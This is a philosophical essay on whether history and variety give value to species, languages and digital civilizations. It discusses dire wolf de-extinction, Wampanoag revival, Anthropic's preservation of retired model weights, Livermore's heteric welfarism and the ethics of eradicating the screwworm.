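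The two explanations lead to different responses to a question that Baum and Owe (2022) find very difficult in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. Should humans allow something superior in all morally relevant respects to replace them, if every human being would die? Someone who considers a long history morally relevant can answer that a new design could not be superior in that respect, so the case cannot arise as described. Cohen's argument applies even if the case does arise, though a large enough gain would outweigh the bias he defends. Baum and Owe suggest keeping Earth and its surroundings for the life already here and reshaping the rest of the cosmos, which would avoid the choice but leave their question unanswered.

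Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, objects that Cohen's principle has the wrong implications for lost things. Suppose scholars found a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by Averroes, and could exchange it for the lost original. The forgery exists and has some value, so Cohen's principle favours keeping it and gives no reason to recover the original. Nebel thinks we should be loyal to Aristotle's book. The same problem would arise for any proposal to restart an old civilization at the expense of a newer one.

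Nebel considers two other explanations of why we should keep valuable things. Samuel Scheffler argues that we have reason to keep them because we value them, and that valuing something involves being attached to it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, similarly points out that breaking attachments is painful. Such accounts have trouble with things nobody cares about, such as a great but unappreciated work of art. Nebel himself proposes that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that we should preserve them when survival is good *for them*. This is easy to accept for people, but more controversial for a sculpture, a friendship, or a civilization considered apart from its members.

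### What the dire wolf pups lack

In April 2025, the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had recovered DNA from a fossil tooth and a skull and made 20 edits across 14 genes in grey wolf cells. They cloned the edited cells, and surrogate dogs gave birth to three pups with thick white coats.

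The canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which publishes the main global list of threatened species, concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. The union defines a proxy as a substitute that represents an extinct form in some respect, such as appearance, behaviour or ecological role. The specialists also said that making such animals does not change the status of an extinct species. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, had defended the name "dire wolf" by saying the company classified species by appearance. She later described the animals as grey wolves with 20 edits.

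This disagreement is partly about what counts as a kind, but the pups would fail most tests for being dire wolves. Colossal estimated that the two species' genomes are about 99.5 per cent identical, which leaves roughly 12 million differences among some 2.4 billion letters. The pups have no dire wolf parents to learn from, and most of the large Ice Age animals that dire wolves hunted are gone. In Rolston's terms, the pups continue the grey wolf's lineage, with a few features taken from a record of the dire wolf's.

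A more exact copy would restore the missing letters, and perhaps in time the behaviour, but Elliot's objection would remain. Someone who shares his view would say that even an animal with a perfect genome lacks unbroken descent from earlier dire wolves. Someone who cares only about variety could welcome a perfect copy as the return of a lost kind. Cohen's argument gives no reason to make the animals, but now that they exist, they may be valuable particular things, whatever their species.

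The announcement also had a political effect similar to the one Elliot worried about. The US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that de-extinction could serve as a bedrock for species conservation. If people believe that laboratories can bring back extinct species, they may put less effort into protecting living ones, even though no laboratory has yet brought one back.

### Revived languages

The evidence from languages is more encouraging. Hebrew had stopped being an ordinary spoken language by about the third century, but Jews went on praying, studying and writing in it. In the late nineteenth century, Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and others began to use it at home and in schools, and it now has millions of native speakers. Modern Hebrew differs a good deal from biblical Hebrew. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann considers it a hybrid of Hebrew and Yiddish, the first language of many revivalists.

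Wampanoag is a better test than Hebrew, which people never stopped using altogether. Wampanoag, a language of south-eastern Massachusetts, had no fluent speakers for more than a century. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, started a project to revive it. She studied linguistics with Ken Hale, who had described Damin. They worked from a Bible translation printed in 1663 and from deeds and letters that Wampanoag people had written, and used related languages to fill the gaps. Baird's daughter grew up as the first native speaker in generations.

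The people who revived Wampanoag could not recover every idiom, the stories nobody wrote down, or what people would have said and composed in it during the century when it had no speakers. But much of what people want from a language returned. Families use it, children can add to it, and the revival helps to make good an earlier injustice. It is also hard to see the new Wampanoag as a forgery, because the people who revived it are the heirs of those who spoke it. Their effort is part of the language's history, much as a family's rebuilding of its burnt house is part of the history of the house.

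Patten judges whether a culture continues by who brings up its new members. This test explains why reviving the Wampanoag language seems different from reviving the dire wolf. The Wampanoag lost their language but survived as a people, so the language returned to a community that already had a claim to it. No dire wolves were alive to raise the pups. If outsiders with no connection to the Wampanoag had learned the language from the same documents, they would have revived its grammar but given it a different history.

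### Seeds and recordings

Archives make revival possible, but they store different things. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside an Arctic mountain in Norway, holds duplicates of more than a million crop seed samples. When war cut researchers off from a major seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back to the vault.

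The resulting wheat descends from the Syrian crop in the ordinary way, because a seed is a living plant at an early stage. Nobody would call the wheat a copy or a fake. Researchers in Israel have grown date palms from seeds about 2,000 years old, so a very long pause evidently doesn't break the line of descent. A DNA sequence on a computer is different because it only describes an organism, and somebody has to build a new one to match.

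Even a living seed leaves out a great deal. Farmers keep selecting seed in the field as pests and weather change, while a variety in the freezer stays as it was. Storing the seed also doesn't preserve the farmer's knowledge of when to sow it or how to cook it.

Language recordings are more like the DNA sequence, because the ability to say something new has to form again in a living mind. Guillaume Leduey, a French teenager, acquired that ability in Eyak by teaching himself from books and recordings, without ever talking to its last native speaker. But a single learner is not a community, and nobody could learn from him what it was like to grow up among Eyak speakers. Seddon distinguishes a culture, which can be living or dead, from a heritage, which can be neither. A complete archive could preserve the heritage forever while the culture remained dead.

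### If a civilization could be paused

A society made of software could leave a much better archive than the Eyak did. Suppose ten million digital minds agree to stop running for a thousand years. Their computers save the complete state of the society at one moment, including every memory, unfinished conversation and shared record, and the simulated places where the members live. A thousand years later, a caretaker loads the saved state and restarts it. The members resume their conversations, and as far as they can tell, no time has passed.

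Restarting a society from a copy resembles sleep more than de-extinction, because nobody has to reconstruct anything. The society continues from its last moment, as the date palms grew from their seeds. Extinction is reversible as long as somebody has a usable copy and the means to run it.

That condition might fail more easily than it sounds. If an archive has a one in a thousand chance of destruction each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With three archives that face independent risks and are never replaced, the chance that at least one survives rises to about 75 per cent. If there is also only an even chance that anyone will want to restart the society, the chance of a restart is about 37 per cent. A digital civilization's extinction becomes irreversible when its last usable copy disappears, which may happen long after the society stops running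 and without anyone noticing.

Three things that normally go together can therefore separate. The first is the stored pattern, the information needed to run the society. The second is the running society, whose members think, argue, enjoy themselves and make new things. The third is the society's history, the chain of causes connecting each stage to earlier ones.

| What happens | Pattern | Running society | History |
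|---|---|---|---|
| The society pauses and resumes from its full state | Same | Stops, then continues | Continues after a gap |
| A second copy starts while the first runs on | Same at first | Two, which may drift apart | Shared until the copying |
| Outsiders rebuild the society from books and recordings | Incomplete | A new one | Linked to the old one only through the records |
| Strangers design an identical society by coincidence | Same | A new one | No link |

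Someone who values only the pattern would see no loss in any row except the third. That view is hard to believe because it implies that an archive nobody ever runs again is as good as a living society. Most of what we value about a civilization happens only while it runs. If its members have moral standing, stopping them permanently may be no better than killing them, even if their files are preserved.

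The last row shows whether history matters separately. The strangers' society would have the same laws, music and apparent memories as the original, but its members would remember founders who never lived in it. Elliot would compare it to the perfect fake Vermeer. A critic could answer that a digital society is more like a poem than a painting. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose work on fakes Elliot cites, observed that a painting can be forged, whereas every accurate copy of a poem is a genuine copy of the poem. Computers constantly move a program's data between chips, so no single physical object was ever the original digital society.

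The critic is right about the medium, but a poem also has an author. If two poets who had never heard of each other wrote the same lines, we would credit each with a separate achievement. So it seems reasonable to treat a society restarted from its own saved state as the original, and the strangers' society as a new one that happens to match it. This does not make the strangers' society worse to live in, and anyone who thinks origins never affect value will see no reason to prefer either.

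Matthes counts a thing as irreplaceable in a meaningful way only if no substitute would be valuable in the same way. Two Warhol prints from the same series, his example, might be perfect substitutes for each other, yet burning one could still be very bad. Likewise, a digital society and a running copy made a minute ago might be perfect substitutes, and destroying one could still be very bad. After a century apart, each may have art and friendships that the other lacks, and neither could fully replace the other. An old backup wouldn't replace either of them, because a society restored from a file saved fifty years before a disaster would come back without those fifty years.

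The possibility of restarting a society could also make others careless with it. A powerful neighbour might offer to switch the society off, use its star's energy and restart it somewhere else later, which is similar to the mining company's promise. Even if the neighbour kept its word, the members would wake to find that societies they had known were gone and that others had made decisions without them in the meantime. They might have good reasons to accept the offer, but a good backup would not entitle the neighbour to decide for them.

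### What Anthropic keeps when it retires a model

AI companies already have to decide what to keep of software they no longer run. On 4 November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine how the model responds. Anthropic also promised to interview models when it retires them and to keep a report alongside the weights.

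Haggstrom asks in *On model weight preservation* why preserving model weights is important. Anthropic says it committed to preserving them to avoid irreversibly closing any doors and to be able to make past models available again, and it calls the commitment a small, low-cost first step. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the drawbacks of retiring models: users lose models they value, researchers can do less, and there may be risks to AI safety and to the models' welfare. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, the company remains uncertain about Claude's moral status and cites "precautionary and prudential reasons" for the way it treats its models.

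In these reasons, Anthropic does not claim that a model is valuable because of its history, or that a world with more kinds of model is better. The users' attachment is the reason closest to Cohen's view, since it resembles his attachment to his eraser. The wish to keep future options available resembles Morrow's argument from caution about biodiversity. One could add an argument from intrinsic value to Anthropic's list.

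Anthropic's commitment is mostly to store the pattern, in this case a model's weights. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly with their number, so it usually shuts old ones down. It kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it on 5 January 2026, partly because the model was popular, but The Decoder notes that it has made no similar commitment for future models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the policy but points out that the promise lasts only as long as the company. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic fails. Any civilization that depended on a single archive would need a similar arrangement.

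A society's saved state also includes much more than its members' weights. The same weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, and they don't record what happens in those conversations. If a digital civilization kept only its members' original weights, restarting it would be more like founding it again than reviving it, because the resulting minds would have the same dispositions but no memory of anything they had done together.

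### A civilization designed last week

Suppose engineers start running a newly designed digital civilization. Within a week, its members have a working government, several kinds of music and a dispute about the calendar. It may already be a good place to live, but does it also have the value that people find in old cultures and species?

Rolston's account of species suggests that a newly designed civilization does not replace an original, because a lineage needs generations to inherit it and the new civilization has had only one. It may be an achievement, but mostly its designers'. If its minds learned from human writing, they might also inherit human stories and arguments. They would then be young members of an old tradition, as Haitian Creole was a new language made largely from old ones. How much this matters depends on whether they keep using what they inherited.

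Cohen's argument gives the opposite answer, because it does not depend on age. In a footnote that Matthes quotes, Cohen distinguishes being valuable because it is old from being valuable because it exists. If the week-old civilization is valuable for its own sake, we already have a reason not to delete it and put a slightly better design in its place. Scheffler's view falls in between, since attachments take time to form. But designers could make the members devoted to their society from the start, and it isn't obvious that installed devotion should count as much as devotion that grew from living there.

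Cohen's argument can also work against variety. If ten thousand exact copies of a civilization already exist, each is a particular valuable thing, so his principle gives a reason to keep them all, even if replacing most of them with different civilizations would make the future slightly better. The principle also gives no reason to start a new civilization where there is none, so a duty to create new kinds would need a separate argument.

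Could the new civilization acquire the value of an old one? *Robert Elliot, "Faking Nature"*, a set of course notes on Elliot's paper, discusses whether human influence on a landscape can "wash out" over time. The idea is attractive for forests, because after enough centuries, growth and decay would have shaped a forest's character much more than the people who planted it did. Similarly, a civilization's members could revise their founders' plans until the original design explained little about how they live.

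But age alone would not do this. A society that protected its founding values against any change and repeated the same week for a thousand years would be old without having inherited or achieved much since it began. Calendar time may also be the wrong measure. If the members think ten thousand times as fast as humans, they experience about 190 years in one week, enough for several generations to grow up and disagree with their elders. Someone who values inheritance should count those generations, but a society whose whole history took place in the past week will not satisfy someone who wants contact with a remote past.

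Designers might try to save time by giving the members memories of a thousand-year history that never took place. The members could feel as loyal to their ancestors as people in old cultures do, but like John in the replanted forest, they would be mistaken about the past. Elliot would say that successful deception does not turn a replica into an original. The deception would also become part of the civilization's real history, and later generations might have reason to resent it.

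A civilization with a real history could still have a stronger claim than a new one, at least when only one of them can run. If the old society has been in storage for three centuries and a newer one now uses the only available computers, Cohen's principle favours the society that is running, while Nebel's example of the lost Aristotle suggests restoring the older one. The comparison with books doesn't hold here, because destroying a forgery kills nobody. If the members of the new society have moral standing, their lives are a much stronger reason to keep it running than the old society's age is to replace it. The old society can also stay in storage as long as someone maintains the archive, and if the computers can run both at half speed, neither has to replace the other.

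## Does variety matter if nobody experiences it?

A civilization has no experiences while it is in storage. A running one might have none either, if its members are machines that trade, argue and compose music without feeling anything. Would differences among such civilizations make a future better? Baum and Owe think that variety can make even a collection of lifeless objects better. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, argues that only variety among experiences matters.

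In 1903 G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one exceedingly beautiful and the other as ugly as possible. He thought we had reason to prefer the beautiful one, but Livermore sees no moral difference between them.

### Three objects in a capsule

Moore also proposed an isolation test, which asks whether a thing would still be good if nothing else existed. Baum and Owe adapt the test to diversity. The universe is about to disappear, and humanity can launch one capsule whose contents will survive forever, though nobody will ever see or use them. The capsule has room for three objects. Baum and Owe go through three versions of the choice, each meant to remove a reason for wanting variety that has nothing to do with variety itself:

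1. **Household objects.** We can send a cup, a ball and a shoe, or three of the same thing. Baum and Owe prefer one of each, because a second cup adds less than the first. But perhaps we value these objects as the last relics of humanity, much as people value Napoleon's hat.
2. **Unknown objects.** We can send a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, or three of one kind. These objects have never existed before, and we know only that they differ from each other. Baum and Owe still prefer one of each, and now there is no link to human history.
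3. **Random selection.** A random process fills the capsule, so nobody chooses anything. Baum and Owe still hope that it will contain one of each.

They conclude from their own intuitions that diversity is at least sometimes intrinsically valuable. They would also prefer a varied group of organisms or people to a uniform one if each life went equally well, though they are less sure of this preference when the people are in terrible pain.

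Another explanation is that we are thinking like curators. People pick one of each thing for a museum case or a time capsule because somebody will look at it later, and the habit may persist even when we know nobody will. This is only a conjecture about psychology, and a preference that began as a useful habit could still be correct, but it gives us a reason to trust the intuition less.

Caution could also explain the preference for unknown objects. Suppose one of the three kinds is precious and the other two are worthless, but we don't know which kind is precious. One of each guarantees one precious object. Three of a kind give a one-in-three chance of three precious objects and a two-in-three chance of none. The expected number is one either way, so someone who dislikes risk will choose one of each even if they don't value variety. Random selection doesn't remove this motive, because we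 still don't know which kind is precious when we hope for a result.

A similar debate concerns variety among lives. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, considers whether we prefer variety only because it is often useful and is a sensible hedge when we don't know what is valuable. MacAskill thinks the preference remains after we allow for both reasons.

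We can test whether people value variety in objects for its own sake by offering them a choice between three identical pebbles and three different ones, all known to be worthless. Nobody needs to hedge against uncertainty about the pebbles' value, so anyone who prefers the different ones is responding to variety itself. This preference will probably be faint. People who don't have it, but would choose different paintings over identical ones, value variety only among things that are already good. They would have to decide whether a civilization that feels nothing is good at all.

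In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a different kind of isolation, a planet hidden behind the centre of the galaxy that we will never see or affect, and asks what we would hope to find there. He would prefer life to bare rock, reefs and rainforests to microbes, and inhabitants who disagree about art and ethics to ones who all think alike. He denies that the value of this variety depends mainly on how a spectator would respond to it, and he admits that he has described his view vividly without arguing for it.

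The variety on Schwitzgebel's planet is isolated from us, but the planet's inhabitants live with it and may enjoy it. Livermore could therefore accept most of what Schwitzgebel hopes for. To separate the two accounts, we would need to imagine a planet with no animals or thinkers and choose between one species of moss and a thousand. Baum and Owe's intuitions favour the thousand, but if mosses feel nothing, Livermore's account gives no reason to prefer either.

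### Why limit variety to experience?

Livermore calls his view heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". It holds that a world is better, other things equal, if its subjective experiences are more varied. A being has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that being. On this view, a world's value also depends on how good its experiences are and how fairly wellbeing is distributed.

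Livermore thinks other defenders of biodiversity have trouble explaining why variety among living things matters morally when variety in a sweet shop does not. He answers that morality concerns others who have an inner point of view. Baum and Owe instead avoid the problem by accepting that variety among ordinary objects has some value too.

On Livermore's account, a species matters to the extent that its members experience the world in their own way, so losing the only animals that navigate by echo would be much worse than losing one of two beetle species with similar experiences. An endangered plant matters only if it affects what animals or people experience. Livermore also counts the loss of languages, religions and ways of life as a loss of ways of experiencing the world. This argument is weak for languages alone if language changes perception only slightly, as the experiments on Russian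 words for blue suggest. It is stronger for whole ways of life, since a nomadic herder and an office clerk have very different days whatever language they speak.

Livermore's account gives no special weight to history. Unlike the arguments of Elliot, Rolston and Cohen, it supports making new kinds as well as keeping old ones. He says the value of diversity is a reason to create new kinds of mind, including artificial ones, if they would experience the world in new ways, though the risks might outweigh that reason.

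### Copied Colonies

Livermore's main example is a choice between two plans for settling space. A society sends enormous vessels to orbit distant stars, and each vessel becomes a permanent home for about a million people. The vessels carry frozen embryos, and robots raise the first generation. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits one set of a million embryos into many sets of identical twins, so every colony has the same founders. Under the Unique Plan, every colony has different founders. The Identical Plan is easier to carry out, so it produces more colonies and more total wellbeing, but the colonies remain very similar.

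Livermore removes two other reasons for preferring the Unique Plan. Different populations might spread the risk of disaster, so he stipulates that the Identical Plan still produces more surviving colonies. People might also think less of their own projects if they knew copies of themselves were doing the same things elsewhere, so he stipulates that the colonists don't mind. Anyone who still thinks the Unique Plan is better in some way has some sympathy for heteric welfarism.

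Livermore gives no figures, but we can add some to see how much variety would have to be worth. Suppose the society can build either 100 identical colonies or 60 unique ones, and each colony has a million people with one unit of welfare each. Suppose also that each distinct kind of colony adds a fixed bonus, *b*. The plans are then worth:

- Identical Plan: 100,000,000 + *b*
- Unique Plan: 60,000,000 + 60*b*

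The Unique Plan is better only if 59*b* is more than 40,000,000, so *b* must exceed about 678,000 units. That is roughly two thirds of the welfare of a whole colony. The required bonus changes greatly with the number of unique colonies the society can afford:

| Unique colonies instead of 100 identical ones | Welfare given up | Bonus needed for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 million | About 10,200 |
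| 90 | 10 million | About 112,000 |
| 60 | 40 million | About 678,000 |
| 10 | 90 million | 10 million |

Someone could therefore value variety and still choose the Identical Plan when the other plan would produce only 60 colonies. To find out whether they value variety at all, we should ask them to choose between the plans when each would produce 100 colonies.

Livermore considers it a serious fault that a fixed bonus treats every new kind as equally different. He prefers a measure by the economist Martin Weitzman, based on the distances between members of a group. We start with any member, then repeatedly add the remaining member nearest to any already included, until we have included everyone. The group's diversity is the sum of the distances at each step. An exact copy adds nothing, and an octopus adds more to a group of horses than a cat does.

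Suppose the distance between each unique colony and its nearest neighbour is only 0.1, on a scale where 1 means extremely different. Sixty colonies then have a diversity of 59 × 0.1 = 5.9. The Unique Plan is then better only if one unit of distance is worth more than about 6.8 million units of welfare.

Livermore also has to decide whether to compare single experiences, lives or whole communities. He imagines two worlds in which Abe, Betty and Caleb each have three experiences. In one world, all three people have X, then Y, then Z. In the other, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so the worlds are equally varied if we compare experiences, but the second is more varied if we compare lives. Livermore favours comparing lives, partly because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins.

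This choice makes his example less persuasive. Even under the Identical Plan, each colony contains a million people with different genes, temperaments and careers. Most lives in a second colony with new founders would probably closely resemble some life in the first, so they would add little on Weitzman's measure. The Unique Plan adds much more variety if each colony develops a culture that makes its members' lives unlike any lived elsewhere. On this account, differences between civilizations therefore matter when they change what it is like to live in them.

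### A pattern that nobody feels

Each colonist experiences only one life, not the variety among the colonies. Livermore accepts that diversity of experience is a feature of the whole system rather than of anyone's experience, so even on his account, nobody need ever experience the variety.

*The Reified Referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the lack of anyone to experience variety as a decisive objection to valuing it. Its author imagines two beings in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first being has a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither being would gain by switching worlds. The author argues that if we call the first world better, we are imagining an observer who compares the rooms and enjoys the contrast, though no such observer exists.

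The author also considers the objection that nobody experiences the total welfare of a world either, yet many people think a larger total is better. The author replies that a total counts only things that somebody feels, whereas a theory that values variety makes one joy count for less because of a relation that nobody feels. This reply works for people who care only about totals, but the author recognizes that it is less helpful to anyone who cares about equality. If the two beings have welfare levels of 2 and 10, neither feels the inequality, but many people would still prefer both to have 6.

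Livermore relies on the same comparison. Egalitarians care about how welfare is distributed among people, even if those people don't mind inequality, and he cares about how it is distributed among kinds of experience. This shows that a pattern can have value even if nobody feels it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the being at level 2 would gain from equality and so has a complaint, while in the sealed rooms nobody would gain from variety.

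### When variety makes someone worse off

The sealed-rooms example keeps wellbeing equal, but Livermore's view is more controversial when variety reduces wellbeing, because it then conflicts with two principles named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. According to Pareto Indifference, two worlds are equally good if everyone has the same wellbeing in both. According to Pareto Ordering, one world is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

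Livermore admits that his view violates both Indifference and Ordering. It must violate Indifference for variety to matter at all, and it must violate Ordering unless variety only breaks ties. Suppose a million people have varied lives at a welfare level of 10, and a change would raise them all to 10.001 while making their lives almost identical. Under Ordering, this is an improvement, but a heteric welfarist may reject it even though everyone gains. Livermore compares this with a familiar objection to egalitarianism, that it can favour making some people worse off when this helps nobody.

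Forethought shows that the conflict would arise for almost any standard theory of population ethics. The argument uses Pareto Ordering and a principle called Anonymity, on which two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each welfare level:

1. In a world called Variety, a vast number of people live very different and excellent lives, some slightly better than others.
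2. Raise everyone to the level of the best-off person without making their lives any less varied. By Pareto Ordering, this is an improvement.
3. In a world called Homogeneity, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety.
4. Everyone in Homogeneity has the same welfare as everyone in the improved world, so by Anonymity the two are equally good.
5. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

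Someone who prefers Variety can accept step 2, because nothing is lost there. They have to reject step 4, which removes all the variety but counts as no change under Anonymity. Livermore keeps versions of the Pareto principles that apply only when comparing worlds with equal diversity, and MacAskill restricts Pareto and Anonymity in a similar way. These restrictions make their theories consistent, but they don't give a critic any new reason to value variety.

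The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to MacAskill that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: some responses* (2026), replies that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value that art, knowledge or nature has apart from welfare. This is a good answer to people who believe in such values. It is less useful to Livermore, because he presents his view as a form of welfarism and hopes to persuade people who think that only welfare matters.

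MacAskill's second reply compares a world to one long life. Most of us would choose a life with many wonderful experiences over one that repeated our best moment forever, even if we never got bored. Some moments in the varied life are less good than they could have been, but we don't think that is unfair. MacAskill suggests that if the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental, we should want variety across lives for the same reason. But a person can remember earlier experiences and see how they fit together, whereas nobody lives through all of Livermore's colonies. The comparison will mainly persuade people who would want a varied life even if they forgot each experience before the next began.

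### Scarce medicine and rare cultures

Livermore also considers whether valuing variety is compatible with treating people as equals. In his Lifesaving Medicine case, doctors can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. If the small group's experiences are more unusual, the value of diversity is a reason to save its members. Members of the large group might reasonably object that their lives are not worth less just because many others live in much the same way.

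Livermore first considers a defence based on insurance. People who don't know how well off they will be might agree to give extra help to whoever turns out badly off. But he rejects this argument because he sees no reason why they would want compensation for having unusual experiences, since people with rare experiences may be rich and powerful. He says equal respect is perhaps important enough that doctors in the medicine case should ignore diversity.

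He thinks variety might matter more in a second case, where a scarce fertility treatment can go to either group. This decision affects existing people less and has a large effect on who will exist later. That difference matters, but would-be parents already exist, and those in the large group could still complain that the clinic had turned them away for being ordinary.

Both cases extend to digital societies. When there is not enough power to run every society, choosing which one to switch off resembles the medicine case, at least if the members have moral standing. Ten conscious copies of one mind would then have as strong a claim to survive as ten very different minds. Choosing which new minds to create resembles the fertility case, though there may be no would-be parents to disappoint. The value of variety could therefore influence which minds a society creates without making anyone's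 life less important once they exist.

MacAskill likewise says that two identical blissful lives are much better than one. He thinks the value added by each extra copy falls only gradually, and that a copy's life is as good for the copy as a unique life would be.

### If AI minds are conscious, or are not

Whether AI civilizations are conscious matters much more to Livermore's account than to Baum and Owe's. The table shows what each account implies for ten thousand star systems full of AI societies.

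| What the societies are like | Baum and Owe's intuitions | Livermore's account |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | No variety | No variety |
| Different laws and art, but nobody is conscious | The differences count | The differences don't count |
| Different laws and art, with nearly identical inner lives | The differences count | The differences count very little |
| Similar laws and art, with very different inner lives | The inner differences count | The inner differences count a great deal |

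If AIs are conscious in unfamiliar ways, Livermore's account could favour them strongly. Suppose sixty human colonies already exist, each at a distance of 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, and one unit of distance is worth 6.78 million units of welfare, about the break-even value in the earlier example. Another unique human colony would add 1 million units of welfare and variety worth 678,000, about 1.68 million in all. Now suppose a colony of a million AIs would, if conscious, have equally good lives and experiences at a distance of 1 from any human experience. It would add about 7.78 million units if its members were conscious and nothing if they were not. The AI colony therefore has the higher expected value if its members have more than about a 22 per cent chance of being conscious.

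MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion about conscious minds. He suggests that a future full of joyful and varied lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human or descended from humans, with no "AI or alien-ish forms of life". But Forethought points out that the technology behind digital minds would also make tiling easier, since a society could perfectly copy whichever mind produces the most welfare from its resources.

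Nobody can yet say with confidence whether the chance of consciousness is above or below 22 per cent. Some theories tie consciousness to how a system processes information, which a computer might imitate, while others tie it to living bodies. Researchers have no agreed test for it. An AI's reports are weak evidence, because a system that learned from human writing could describe joy or pain convincingly without feeling either. It might also describe familiar human feelings while having experiences very different from ours, so we could underestimate the difference. Livermore says only that artificial systems could in theory have experiences if the physical basis of consciousness is not limited to biology.

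Philosophers also disagree about whether moral standing requires consciousness. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that many think it does, including Peter Singer, Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum, but that the number who doubt it seems to be growing. If the doubters are right, an AI without feelings might have interests, perhaps because its aims can succeed or fail. Variety among such AIs would still not matter on Livermore's account, which requires experience, but it could matter on a version of MacAskill's view, since Forethought allows variety in satisfied preferences to matter in place of variety in experiences.

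## Is variety still good when some of the kinds are harmful?

Livermore's colonists lead good lives, and the objects in Baum and Owe's capsule harm nobody, but many real kinds are harmful. The variola virus, which causes smallpox, killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended the disease in the late 1970s. Officially, it now survives only in freezers at two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

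According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the organization's advisers agree that the laboratories should keep the virus for research on smallpox and mpox, a related disease. WHO's member states endorsed this in 2024 and plan to review it by 2029. They had resolved in 1996 and 1999 that the laboratories should destroy their stocks, but WHO notes that they still needed to agree on a date.

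The advisers want to keep the virus because it is useful. Someone who values every kind for its own sake could want to keep it even if researchers had nothing more to learn from it. The virus infects nobody while it is frozen, but storing it carries some risk, so an international team inspects the laboratories every two years, as WHO (2026) reports. Destroying the stocks would not guarantee extinction, because scientists can now build the virus from publicly available information. A harmful kind that survives only by continuing to do harm is a harder case.

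### The case against the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat the living flesh, and the infections that follow can kill a healthy steer within weeks. The United States eliminated the fly from its territory in 1966 by releasing billions of males sterilized with radiation. Wild females that mated with them laid eggs that never hatched.

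The fly has since come back. Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) describes how it broke through a barrier of sterile flies in Panama in 2023 and spread north, with about 51,000 confirmed cases in Mexico and 120 in the United States. Factories produce about 150 million sterile flies a week, less than a third of what the 1960s campaign needed.

Scientists have developed a modified strain whose female larvae survive only if given an antibiotic, so breeders can raise only males by withholding it. Polansek and Schlitz (2026), in *US tests GMO flies in rush to fight flesh-eating livestock pest*, reported that researchers in Panama were preparing the first outdoor tests of these flies, in mesh cages. A further step would be a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half. If the change killed females,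 it could spread for many generations until the species died out.

Should anyone do this? Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, considered the question in the journal *Science*. The 19 authors included ethicists, ecologists and one of the scientists behind the modified strain. Their case against the screwworm runs roughly as follows:

1. The screwworm causes severe suffering, including to animals in human care.
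2. Only complete eradication is likely to end this suffering for good.
3. Losing the species would probably do little ecological damage.
4. Whatever intrinsic value the species has does not outweigh the suffering.
5. So it is permissible to eliminate the species.

Most of the authors accepted this conclusion but thought deliberate extinction would be acceptable only extremely rarely. Premise 2 explains much of their caution. Mosquitoes of the *Anopheles gambiae* group spread malaria and so cause far more human suffering than the screwworm does, yet the authors did not endorse eliminating them. As four of them explain in The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, people can attack the malaria parasite instead of the mosquito. They add that economic interest alone would not justify an extinction, and that the suffering of domestic animals moved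 them most.

The authors treat a species' intrinsic value as important but not overriding. They argue that the screwworm's intrinsic value must be one that any species has just by being a species, because people who live with the fly regard it as one of the worst pests. They call claims about such value highly contested. But the fly's unpopularity doesn't rule out a value specific to it. On Rolston's view, its lineage is a long natural achievement whether or not anybody likes it, and a defender of that view would have to say that the suffering outweighs the achievement.

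The authors also worry about their own motives. Conservationists often say that all species have equal intrinsic value, but disgust, or a belief that some animals rank lower than others, may influence those who would eliminate a parasite. In a later Hastings Center essay, a speaker who shows audiences pictures of infected flesh asks how we can be sure that such images keep our attention on what matters. The same worry would apply to judging a civilization whose members looked or behaved repulsively but did no harm.

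Reason's *Flesh-Eating Screwworms Are Back. Gene Drives Could Stop Them for Good* (2026) quotes the *Science* article to support driving all sorts of pests extinct, including invasive rodents. Kaebnick and colleagues reject extending the case that far. They oppose using a gene drive to clear rats from an island if it carries more than a negligible risk of losing the species worldwide, even though the rats threaten many native birds. *The ethics of species extinctions* points out that one can argue for or against an extinction on the basis of either nature's value or welfare, so the dispute does not simply divide people who value nature from people who value welfare.

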